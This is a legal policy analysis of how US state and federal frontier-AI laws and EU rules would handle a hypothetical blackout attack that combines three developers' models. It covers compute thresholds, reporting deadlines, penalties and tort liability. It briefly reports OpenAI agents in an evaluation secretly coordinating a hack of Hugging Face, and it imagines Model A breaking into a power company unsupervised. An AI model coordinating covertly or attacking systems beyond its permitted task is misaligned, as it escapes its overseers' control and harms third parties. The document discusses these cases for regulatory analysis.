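California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", which had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to "covered model derivatives". Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone had changed without fine-tuning or had fine-tuned within certain limits. Critical harm could come from a covered model or a derivative, so the original developer would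 have had to take reasonable care over copies that other people changed.

SB 1047 also had a rule for when responsibility moved to someone else. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. The current laws have no equivalent rule.

However, the clause on fine-tuned derivatives was badly drafted. It covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, it excluded a copy fine-tuned for $1,000, even though safeguards are far more likely to be removed that way. A court might have corrected this by looking at the rest of the bill, which clearly anticipated people removing safeguards. Neither reading would have covered Model C, because a modified copy counted as a derivative only if the original was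 a covered model.

The first RAISE Act instead covered some smaller models because of how they were made. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which gives the small model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the act, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if the larger model was above the frontier threshold and the computing power for the distillation cost more than $5 million, even if the smaller model was far below 10^26 operations.

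The first RAISE Act's rule on distilled models might have covered some of the Claude models that are now outside the definition. Nesov speculates that one recent Opus model may owe some of its ability to distillation from a larger Anthropic model. If so, and if the other conditions were met, the first Act could have counted it as a frontier model despite its lower operation count. The current definition depends on the operations used to train the model itself and does not expressly add those used to train a larger model whose outputs served as training data.

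The distillation rule would have had less effect on small companies, because its duties fell only on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. A company whose distilled models cost $6 million each would have needed to make 17 to pass that figure. If Model C were a single $6 million copy of Model A's abilities, it would have been a frontier model, but its developer would still have had no duties.

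The rule also had gaps that a developer could have exploited. It covered only distillation from a model above the threshold, so it excluded a model distilled from another distilled model. The smaller model also had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", and a developer could dispute whether it did. The definition referred to supervised learning, in which a model learns from example answers, so it might not have covered a small model that improved through reinforcement learning with a larger model grading its outputs.

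### Moving the line

The simplest response would be to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations. That would cover a model of the size Nesov now suggests for Opus 4, but also Llama 3.1, which is more than two years old and well behind today's leading models. Because better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, any fixed threshold will cover some weak models and miss some strong ones.

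By Nesov's figures, this can happen quickly. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a company could now match it with 10^26. The law requires more than 10^26, so a model that used exactly that amount would not be a frontier model. Another threefold improvement would reduce the operations needed for the same ability to about 3.3 × 10^25.

A bill with a 10^25 threshold is already circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in October that the Anthropic-drafted bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm startups. The concern is reasonable if the threshold is the only condition. A revenue test like the one in the state laws would exempt startups from the heavier duties while still covering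 large companies' models.

California could reconsider the training-compute threshold through the Department of Technology's recommendations on definitions, which are due by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the definition will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Developers can usually predict a model's training compute because they plan their training runs. The large revision to the compute estimates for Opus suggests that outsiders have difficulty verifying it.

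The department can only recommend changes, so the Legislature would have to pass another bill to lower the threshold. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the late amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered and replaced it with the department's yearly recommendations.

The FRONTIER Act would be less flexible in one respect. The July version from the US House of Representatives uses the same 10^26 threshold and lets a federal official raise it by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are the main reason to lower the threshold. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version in November that adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems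 that improve themselves.

Another option is to measure what a model can do. Kaplan discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This measure tracks ability more closely than an operation count does. But it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it would be an incomplete test for the listed acts.

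California may also rely less on the line in future. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and wider reporting of safety incidents. The Legislature would have to decide which companies and models these proposals covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats the choice of companies as one of the early design decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

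### When the same information is available elsewhere

The exclusion for publicly accessible information can apply even to a model above the threshold. A model's answer can fall outside the definition if the information is also available from a textbook, scientific article or ordinary website. Availability from another general-purpose model doesn't count, because the source must be something "other than a foundation model".

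The exclusion for publicly available information does not count foundation models as public sources. This matters most when several models can give the same answer. Suppose Models A and B can both explain a dangerous step in making a nerve agent, and no book or website does. If each model counted as a public source for the other, the exclusion would cover both developers, although the public could get the explanation only from their models. A smaller Model C that gives the same explanation would not count as a public source either, because a model too small to be a frontier model can still be a foundation model.

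SB 1047 had a weaker version of the exclusion, which required a source other than a covered model or a covered model derivative. An AI model below the coverage threshold could therefore count as a public source. Information from Model A could have been excluded if an ordinary person could reasonably have obtained it from a free copy of Model C. That exception could have become very large, because so many strong models are now below 10^26. The first RAISE Act had no exclusion for public information in its definition of critical harm, so the problem would not have arisen.

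The current wording still leaves some loopholes. A specialized AI tool for designing proteins might not be general enough to count as a foundation model, so if it were free online, its output could count as another source. A person could also ask Model C for the nerve agent explanation and post the answer on a website. The website is literally "a source other than a foundation model", so once the page was public, Model A's developer could rely on it. A state could argue that the information still came from a model, but the text refers to where the public can get the information, not who first wrote it. The developer probably has the better argument, at least if the page was easy to find before Model A gave the answer.

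The exclusion covers only information, so it would not apply to Model A's break-in at the power company in the invented attack. The break-in is conduct, even though public hacking guides exist. Model B's developer might use the exclusion for general advice in the model's preparatory work, but not for a newly discovered flaw in the power company's network.

### The federal wording on weapons

The July version of the FRONTIER Act keeps this exclusion, but its weapons clause could undermine it because the clause covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". The clause does not rule out another foundation model as the public source. If anyone could download Model C and get the same help with a weapon, Model A's developer could argue that its assistance was publicly available and that no listed act had occurred.

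The omission supports the developer, because courts usually assume that legislators who use a phrase in one place and leave it out in another intended a difference. The wording also refers to assistance, not only information, and a free model that can answer follow-up questions and correct mistakes arguably provides assistance that a textbook does not.

Taken literally, though, the argument would also make Model A's own help "publicly available", because any member of the public can pay to use the model. The weapons clause would then apply mainly to models that the public could not use, which can't be what the drafters intended. Excluding only the model's own help would not solve the problem, because two competing closed models would each make the other's help count as publicly available. The clause works properly only if no foundation model counts as a public source, which is what the exclusion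 provides.

A court should therefore probably read the clause and the exclusion together, and hold that an open-weight model does not excuse a closed one. The risk that a court would rule otherwise is high enough that Congress should fix the text by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons clause.

Even if a court accepted the developer's argument, the argument would cover only help of the same kind and quality that Model C could give. If Model C could list the ingredients of a weapon but Model A could also work out why a reaction kept failing, that additional help would not be publicly available. The developer would have to compare the two models in some detail, which is the purpose of an assessment of added risk.

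### Added risk in developers' safety frameworks

The state laws let large frontier developers choose the capability thresholds in their published frameworks. Developers can base those thresholds on how much harm a model makes possible compared with a world without such models, or only on how much it adds to what other companies' models already make possible.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The model's effect is the increase in success rate among those with access. The result depends heavily on what the group without access may use. If that group has only the internet, the test measures what the model adds to ordinary sources, but if it also has rival models, the test measures only what the new model adds to those.

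Four developers' frameworks illustrate the choice:

- **OpenAI**, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, compared a model's help with biological and chemical threats to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were widespread. It could reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. But it had to announce the change, conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the competitor.
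- **Anthropic**, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, set thresholds by what a model could do, such as significantly helping someone with basic technical training to make a weapon. It might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, because its own addition to the risk would then be small.
- **Google DeepMind**, in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, also used capability thresholds, including a substantial increase in a person's ability to cause mass casualties. It stated that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.
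- **Meta**, in its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, built the comparison into its most serious threshold, which asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model that gave the same help as an existing tool might not do so.

The first three mostly considered other companies when choosing safeguards, whereas Meta did so when deciding how dangerous the model was. Companies often revise these documents (Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026), so a regulator would need to check the version in force when the developer assessed its model.

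### Whether to discount for other models

Discounting has a sensible purpose. If Model C is already free to download and gives the same help as Model A, blocking that help in Model A may inconvenience researchers without stopping any attackers. A strict developer could also lose customers to a careless one without making the public any safer. The argument is fairly strong for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies.

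The availability of Model B is a weaker reason for Model A's developer to relax its protections when Model B is closed than when it is open-weight. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards, suspend customers or withdraw the model next month. If Model A's developer had already relaxed its protections, the public would lose both those protections and the benefit of any new restrictions on Model B.

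Discounting can also hide a large risk that several companies create together. Suppose 10% of novices complete a dangerous task using only the internet, and 40% do so with any one of Models A, B and C or with all three. Each model raises the success rate by 30 percentage points over the internet alone, but adds nothing if the other two are already available. Every developer could conclude that its model was harmless at the margin, although the three models together had quadrupled the success rate.

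The same thing can happen over time. If a company accepted any new model that added less than five percentage points to the success rate with existing models, ten releases that each added three points would all pass the test, but together they would raise the rate from 10% to 40%. OpenAI's fixed comparison with 2021 tools avoids this, because earlier AI models never become part of the baseline.

Comparing a model with its rivals can also reveal more risk, if testers let people combine models. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone, 15% with the addition of either Model A or Model C, and 45% with both, because Model C gives instructions that Model A refuses to give and Model A corrects Model C's errors. Model A then adds five percentage points to the internet alone but 30 to Model C, so testing Model A by itself would miss most of the danger. Attackers already combine models,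 so a developer that lowers its risk estimate because similar models are available should also test combinations.

The legal definition gives a developer little support for lowering its risk assessment on the grounds that competitors' models offer the same help. A rival model that the attacker never uses does not make the developer's own contribution any less material, so a developer that finds no catastrophic risk on those grounds alone is probably applying the wrong test.

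Enforcing this would be harder, because a developer whose framework openly adopts an added-risk test does not depart from the framework by using it. A state would have a better case if the developer reported "no catastrophic risk" when it had found only that the model added little to existing risks. That statement could be materially misleading, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith. It is safer for the developer to publish both the model's effect compared with ordinary sources and its effect when rival models are available, and to use the comparison with rivals only to choose safeguards.

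## Reporting and penalties when several developers are involved

After the hypothetical attack, each frontier developer must decide for itself whether to report. The duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so a company can describe several of its own models in one report. None of the three laws provides for a joint report by two companies or excuses one company because another has already reported.

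Model A's developer clearly has to report. Model B's developer must also report on the broad reading, under which another company's frontier model can do the listed act, and may have to even on the narrow reading. A critical safety incident includes harm from "a catastrophic risk" that has materialized, and the laws do not specify whose risk, so the attack qualifies because of Model A alone. A state could argue that the attack also pertains to Model B, which did the preparatory work. But "pertaining to" is loose enough to cover a model that wrote one routine email, so a court would probably require a closer connection, such as a material contribution, before penalizing anyone. Model C's developer has no duty on any reading, because it has no frontier models.

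### When the clocks start

Suppose the attack happens on March 1, 2027, and newspapers report the 64 casualties two days later. On March 5, Model A's developer finds the attacker's sessions in its records. Model B's developer notices nothing until investigators contact it on April 10.

California's 15 days run from discovery. Reading about a blackout should not start them, since the developer also has to know that its model was involved. In Illinois, a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72 hours. The New York State Senate's text has the same trigger and a second one, the developer's own "determination" that there has been an incident. A developer might claim the later deadline because the text joins the two with "or", but this is unconvincing, since a company could then gain time by putting off its determination.

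| | Learns enough to report | New York and Illinois deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's developer | March 5 | March 8 | March 20 |
| Model B's developer | April 10 | April 13 | April 25 |
| Model C's developer | not relevant | no duty | no duty |

Both companies would be on time, but the states might first hear of Model B five weeks after they heard of Model A.

The gap arises because each company sees only part of the attack. Model A's developer has a record of the commands its model ran and any text the attacker pasted in, but can't tell whether a person, Model B or Model C wrote that text. Model B's developer sees someone directing technical work on a network, which may look like ordinary administration until an investigator names the victim. Either company may see less if the attacker reached its model through a cloud provider, or had a business account whose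 terms prevent the developer from keeping prompts.

If Model A's developer recognized Model B's work in its own records, the three laws would not require it to tell Model B's developer. If it did so anyway, the message could start that company's reporting period, because the reasonable-belief test does not depend on where the facts come from. New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, already has a cybersecurity rule that works similarly. *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, Big I New York's guide for insurance agencies, explains that the rule's 72-hour reporting period can start when an outside vendor tells an agency about a breach. The comparison is imperfect because the cybersecurity rule expressly covers incidents at vendors, while the AI law does not mention other developers.

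A company that monitors its models poorly may discover an incident later, which also pushes back its deadline for reporting it. The main check on this is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents. A developer that skipped the monitoring it had promised would be breaking its own framework, which is a separate violation. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, and Illinois does not require one from anyone until 2028.

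The 24-hour duty applies when the danger is continuing. If Model A's developer saw on March 5 that the attacker still had access to a second power company, it would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by March 6 rather than wait for the 72-hour deadline.

Developers have no general duty to warn of an attack that someone is still preparing. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have occurred already, and the fourth concerns a model deceiving its own developer. If Model B's developer had spotted the preparatory work in February and closed the account, it would not have had to report anything. California's vetoed SB 1047 was broader. It would have covered incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, including through unauthorized use of a model, and would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general. Under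 that wording, the state might have heard about the preparations before the attack.

### Duplicate and missing reports

The reporting forms make it hard to connect two reports of the same event. All three laws provide for reports to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. They do not require the developer to name other models, the victim or the place. Even the dates might differ if Model A's developer gave the day of the blackout and Model B's developer gave the day of the preparatory work.

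Developers and the public can already submit confidential reports through *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting page of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, but the page has no instructions for incidents involving several companies.

Each state will publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. The laws refer to information about incidents, not about reports, so an agency should count the attack once. Counting reports instead, or adding up the three states' figures, could give a total that is far too high. The next table assumes that all three laws apply to both models.

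| Who reports | Reports to each state | Reports in all three states | Casualties if every report counts as a separate event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of Models A and B | 2 | 6 | 384 |
| Model A's developer only | 1 | 3 | 192 |
| Neither developer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true number is 64 in every row. The last row could occur if both developers compared only their own share of the harm with the threshold. An event that one company reports in December and another in January might also appear in two successive summaries. Outsiders could not easily correct these errors because the published information is anonymized and aggregated.

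The states' territorial rules do little to reduce the duplication. New York's act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which probably includes any widely sold model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's law has no such express limit and may apply beyond the state. None of the definitions requires the victims to be in the enacting state, so an attack in Texas could produce the same six reports.

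A state might also miss a report because of a provision meant to spare developers duplicate work. California may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent reporting rules, and a developer that declares it will follow those rules then complies with California's. The federal rules do not have to require a report to California. If Model A's developer chose this route and Model B's did not, California might receive only the report about the preparatory work. New York avoids the problem by requiring developers to send its office copies of their federal reports at the same time. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that in Illinois a federal standard must also match the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits. Unlike New York, Illinois does not require developers to send it copies of their federal reports.

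Members of the public can fill some of the gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York's Department of Financial Services has confirmed that the public will be able to report incidents once the law is in effect. A security company that had traced all three models, or Model C's developer, could describe the whole attack, including Model C's part. Outside researchers uncovered most of the recorded attacks that combined several companies' models, so their reports may well be the most complete. But the states must review only frontier developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

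In California, employees can also be a source of information. SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models, with no minimum amount of training compute. Suppose Model B had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but its developer had also trained a model above that threshold. The company would not have had to report Model B's role, but the law would have protected a safety employee who told the attorney general that the model posed a substantial danger to the public. The law would not protect employees of Model C's developer, because that company is not a frontier developer.

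### Sharing reports and asking about other models

State agencies could match reports more easily if they exchanged them. New York's office may send incident reports to "other governmental entities", a term broad enough to include agencies in other states. California and Illinois list their legislatures, governors, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as recipients, so it is less clear that either could send a report to New York. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

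Narayan gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation found an unintended way to communicate and coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. Whatever the law would have required, OpenAI could describe all of its agents in one report. When the models come from different companies, there may be nobody who can describe all the agents involved.

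New York could improve the reports without new legislation, because its office may adopt rules requiring more information, including about what happened after an incident. A useful rule would require developers to identify the victim and any other models they know or suspect were involved, and would let the office give related reports a common case number. It should not require a company to find out what a competitor's model did, since the company may be unable to do so within 72 hours.

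The office is new and, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have issued such a rule. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported its first full-time appointment in September. The office opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

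Registration may help after a shared incident. Large frontier developers in New York and Illinois must name three contacts, including one responsible for answering the state's inquiries. After the first report about the attack, an official could ask every registered company to check for the same attacker. Model B's developer might then have learned of its part in March instead of April. The request would not reach Model C's developer, which would not be on the list.

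California's emergency office has no comparable rulemaking power over incident reports. However, the law requires its reporting system to "include" the four items, which arguably leaves room for an optional question about other models. This would be useful because a developer that knows about another model will often want to tell the state.

### SB 1047's duty to make harm attributable

SB 1047 would have addressed the problem before an incident happened. Before releasing a model, developers would have had to take reasonable care to make its actions, and any resulting harm, attributable to it. The duty would also have covered modified copies, but it applied only "to the extent reasonably possible". The bill did not prescribe a method.

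The developer of a closed model can keep records that link each action to an account and a time. It could also store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for every file the model produces. If Model B wrote attack code and the attacker gave the unchanged file to Model A, the fingerprints in the two companies' records would match. Investigators could then connect the two models without either company handing over its customers' conversations. Even a small edit to the file would change the fingerprint, so this method would catch only careless attackers.

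The New York and Illinois laws, like SB 53, have no such duty. All three require developers to keep unredacted versions of some published documents for five years but set no minimum period for usage records. If the preparatory work took place on February 20 and Model B's developer deletes its logs after 30 days, the relevant logs would be gone by April 10. Unless the investigators had their own evidence, the company might never have enough facts to form a reasonable belief, and so might never have to report.

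An attribution duty would have had limits even if Newsom had signed the bill. Model C was too small to be a covered model, and an attacker who runs a model privately can turn off its record-keeping. Even good records would show what each model did without establishing how much of the harm it caused, but they would have made it much easier to decide whether Model B's contribution was material.

### New York's clause on other responsible parties

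A clause in New York's law preserves a large developer's ability to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible, but leaves open whether that argument would succeed.

In a penalty case over a missed report, Model B's developer usually could not avoid liability by arguing that Model A carried out the attack, because the violation is the failure to report. The argument could still reduce the penalty if a court thought that missing a report about a supporting role was less serious. It is more relevant in a lawsuit over compensation, where the court has to decide who caused the loss.

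The Illinois General Assembly's act and AGORA's copy of SB 53 have no such clause, but this probably makes little difference because neither law prohibits a developer from blaming someone else. Although New York's clause mentions only large developers, it probably doesn't stop smaller ones from making the same argument.

A developer that blames another company may violate the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Model B's developer announced that its model had played no part, even though its own logs showed that Model B had found the security flaw, the statement would probably be a violation. An honest mistake would not be a violation if it was reasonable at the time.

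### Penalties for each developer's own violation

The attorney general can seek a separate penalty from each large developer that breaks the law, and one company's past violations do not raise another's maximum penalty. If Model A's developer had violated New York's act before and Model B's had not, the maximum for a missed report would be $3 million for Model A's developer and $1 million for Model B's.

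Suppose neither developer had a previous violation and both failed to report the attack in all three states. Each could owe at most $3 million for those failures, or $6 million together, which is 0.4% of the $1.5 billion in damage. A developer that had also ignored its own framework could owe more, because that is a separate violation. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and a court might well consider it more serious to conceal a larger disaster, but the maximum for each violation would be the same even with ten times as many casualties.

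The penalties for missed reports apply only to *large* frontier developers. If Model B's developer had trained a frontier model but had revenue of $400 million, it would have the same duty to report as Model A's developer but would face no civil penalty under these provisions for failing to report.

Earlier versions set higher maximum penalties. Morrison Foerster notes that before New York's 2026 amendment, a first violation could have cost a developer up to $10 million and each later one up to $30 million, ten times the current limits. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation that caused death, injury or property damage would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If Model A's training had cost $400 million and Model B's $150 million, the limits for a first violation would have been $40 million and $15 million.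 These limits too would have stayed the same however many people the attack hurt.

SB 1047 could also have made affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability, so the state could have collected the full amount from any one of them. It had no such rule for independent developers whose models an attacker had combined.

### The European Union's serious-incident rules

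The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights. The Act has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion for reporting. One death is enough, so the duty to report would rarely depend on whether regulators count the total harm or each model's share.

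The word "indirectly" can cover a model in a supporting role. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image and a doctor who harms the patient by relying on the result. That guidance concerns high-risk AI systems, not the developers of general-purpose models, but the definition is the same. Model B's preparatory work could similarly have led to the deaths through what the attacker and Model A did next.

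Providers of general-purpose models must report serious incidents if their models have "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. If Model C had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, its developer would have no duties under the three state laws but would probably have to report in Europe. A developer that publishes its model's weights still has this duty, although it might not know that anyone had used the model in an attack.

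The Act requires these providers to report "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies can choose to sign, sets specific deadlines:

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
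| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. If the invented attack had happened in Europe, Model B's developer would have had until April 12 to report, or until April 20 if people had died but the disruption to the power supply was reversible.

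The Code also requires more detail than the American forms. A company must describe the chain of events and the evidence of its model's involvement, and later analyze the causes. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, whereas amended reports are optional in the three states. According to the Code, information about an incident is often scattered and may be lost before a provider hears of it, so providers should keep relevant records in advance. This record-keeping is the closest European counterpart to SB 1047's attribution duty.

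In the EU, reports about general-purpose models all go to the European Commission's AI Office, although national authorities may receive them too. If several companies reported the same attack, the office could compare their reports. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit would be €300 million.

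## Who pays when several developers are liable

The victims of the hypothetical attack would have to sue under tort law to recover their losses. If a court found several developers liable, it would decide how much the victims could collect from each one, and the developers would then argue over how to split the cost. California, New York and Illinois have different rules on this, although their AI laws are nearly identical.

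The victims would first have to win, usually by proving that a developer was careless or its model defective, and that this caused their losses. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model's behavior closely resembles a crime, a jury be allowed to find the developer careless without further evidence. That would help the victims more against Model A's developer, because Model A attacked without supervision, than against Model B's developer, whose model did what a person told it to do. Suppose the victims do win against all three developers.

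### Divisible and indivisible harm

If the evidence shows which party caused which part of the damage, the harm is divisible, and each party owes only for its own part. For example, if Model A destroyed a $20 million transformer and Model B separately wiped $5 million worth of files at another company, Model A's developer would owe $20 million and Model B's developer would owe $5 million.

The harm from the blackout is indivisible because Model A used Model B's preparatory work and Model C's plan, so nobody can attribute a particular death or ruined machine to just one of them. Under joint and several liability, the victims can collect the whole loss from any liable party, which can then bring contribution claims to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The victims cannot collect more than their total loss under either rule.

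If every liable party can pay, the two rules end up dividing the cost the same way. They differ when a liable party is bankrupt, unidentified or out of the courts' reach, and the attacker may well be all three. Roughly half of the states use pure several liability, according to Silverman (2026). That paper, *New York at the Crossroads*, was written for a free-market think tank that wants New York to narrow its liability rules.

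### The rules in three states

California's *Civil Code section 1431.2*, as published by Public.Law, makes each defendant liable only for its own share of non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic damages, which include medical costs, lost earnings and property repairs. The victims could therefore collect all $1.5 billion of property damage from any one of the three developers.

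In *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992), the Supreme Court of California applied this rule to a 15-year-old farm worker whose arm went into a grape harvester. The jury put 40% of the fault on the manufacturer, 45% on the employer and 15% on the boy, who could not sue his employer in tort. The manufacturer had to cover the employer's share of the $355,000 in economic damages, but not of the $300,000 for pain and suffering. It owed $421,750 before any credit for workers' compensation, whereas 40% of all the damages would have been $262,000.

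In *DaFonte*, the court held that the fault of everyone who caused the injury counts, whether or not they are in the lawsuit. A California appeals court had already applied the same approach to a crime in *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991). A man assaulted a customer in a bar's parking lot, and the bar, which was 20% at fault, owed only 20% of the non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering. An AI developer could similarly use an attacker's fault to reduce what it owed for non-economic damages. The attacker could not use the developer's fault in the same way, because the California Supreme Court held in 2020 that the rule does not reduce an intentional wrongdoer's liability.

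New York limits joint liability only in personal injury cases. Under the New York State Senate's *Limited liability of persons jointly liable* (2014), a defendant with 50% or less of the total liability owes only its own share of non-economic loss. Joint and several liability still applies to economic loss and property damage. The limit does not protect a defendant that acted with reckless disregard for others' safety (Justia's copy of *NY CPLR § 1602*, 2024). If Model A's developer had known about the attack and left the account open, it might have to pay for all of a victim's pain and suffering.

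In New York, an attacker's share of the fault can greatly reduce what a negligent defendant pays. In *Roseboro v New York City Tr. Auth* (2004), robbers had beaten a man and thrown him onto subway tracks, where a train killed him. A transit clerk had slept through the attack in front of a monitor that showed it. The jury put 80% of the fault on the transit authority and 20% on the robbers, who were not in the lawsuit. The Appellate Division, First Department thought this ignored the evidence and ordered a new trial unless the plaintiff accepted 20% for the authority and 80% for the robbers. That would reduce the authority's share of the $500,000 for pain and suffering from $400,000 to $100,000.

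But a New York court ignores an absent person's fault if the victim proves that they made reasonable efforts to bring that person under the court's jurisdiction and could not. Victims of an anonymous hacker could probably prove this. The developers might therefore owe more if the attacker escaped abroad than if the attacker were in a New York prison.

Under the section of Illinois law titled *Joint liability*, a defendant with less than 25% of the fault owes only its own share of most losses, but every defendant is jointly liable for medical costs. The section also covers physical damage to property. A claim for deleted files might fall outside it, and the older rule of joint liability could then apply.

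An Illinois jury counts the attacker's fault only if someone brings the attacker into the lawsuit, so a developer has a strong reason to do that. The hospital in *Doe v. Alexian Brothers Behavioral Health Hospital* (2019) used this tactic against a former employee who had sent a patient a cruel letter that drew on her mental health records. The patient dropped her claim against the employee, but the hospital brought the employee back in with a contribution claim, and the jury put 80% of the fault on the employee and 20% on the hospital. The Appellate Court of Illinois ordered a new trial because a question to the jury had been confusing, so the case only illustrates how jurors may divide fault.

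To compare the states, suppose one victim of the attack has $1 million of medical costs, $1 million of lost earnings and $2 million of pain and suffering. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the attacker, 19% each to the developers of Models A and B, and 12% to Model C's developer. If the jury cannot count the attacker's fault, the developers' percentages double to 38%, 38% and 24%. The table shows how much the victim could collect from Model A's developer alone.

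| | Attacker's fault counts | Attacker's fault does not count |
|---|---|---|
| California | $2.38 million | does not arise |
| New York | $2.38 million | $2.76 million |
| Illinois | $1.57 million | $4 million |

Illinois has both the lowest and highest figures because leaving out the attacker raises the share assigned to Model A's developer from 19%, below the threshold for joint liability, to 38%, above it.

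Settlements can have a similar effect. According to an Illinois Courts note to the state's model jury instructions, a jury applying the 25% rule must disregard the fault of defendants who have settled. Suppose the attacker is not in the case and Model A's developer settles. Model C's developer would then have 24 of the remaining 62 percentage points of fault, or about 39%, and would become jointly liable for whatever the settlement had left unpaid, even though its own conduct had not changed.

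### Why market share is a poor guide

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed a different division of liability, by market share. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug that could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug, and decades later Sindell could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

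Market-share liability makes up for missing evidence about which company caused the harm. In the invented attack, everyone knows that all three models contributed. DES was also much the same whoever made it, so a company's sales were a reasonable measure of the risk it had created, whereas AI models differ in what they can do and how easily people can misuse them. If Model A had 60% of the market and Model B had 10%, Model A's developer would pay six times as much as Model B's under market-share liability, even if the two models had contributed equally to the attack.

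The method would fit a little better if investigators knew that the attacker had used an open-weight model but could not tell which one. But download counts would be a weak measure of risk, because a rarely used model might be the best at planning attacks. Victims in Illinois probably could not rely on it, since the state's Supreme Court rejected the method for DES in 1990.

### Ways to calculate a share

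Suppose the attack could have done some damage with fewer models. Experts estimate the property damage for every combination, in billions of dollars:

| Models used | Damage |
|---|---|
| A alone | 0.2 |
| B alone | 0.2 |
| C alone | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.6 |
| B and C | 0.6 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 |

The simplest method is equal division, which gives each developer $0.5 billion. It requires no estimates, but a developer whose model barely contributed to the harm would pay as much as the others.

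Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage based on how badly it behaved and how its conduct led to the harm. If Model A's developer had ignored warnings that its safeguards were failing, a jury might assign it 60% ($0.9 billion) and the other two 20% each ($0.3 billion each). American courts have long experience with this method, but jurors do not have to show any calculation, and two juries could reach very different percentages. In *Roseboro*, the jury and the appeals judges took opposite views of the same facts.

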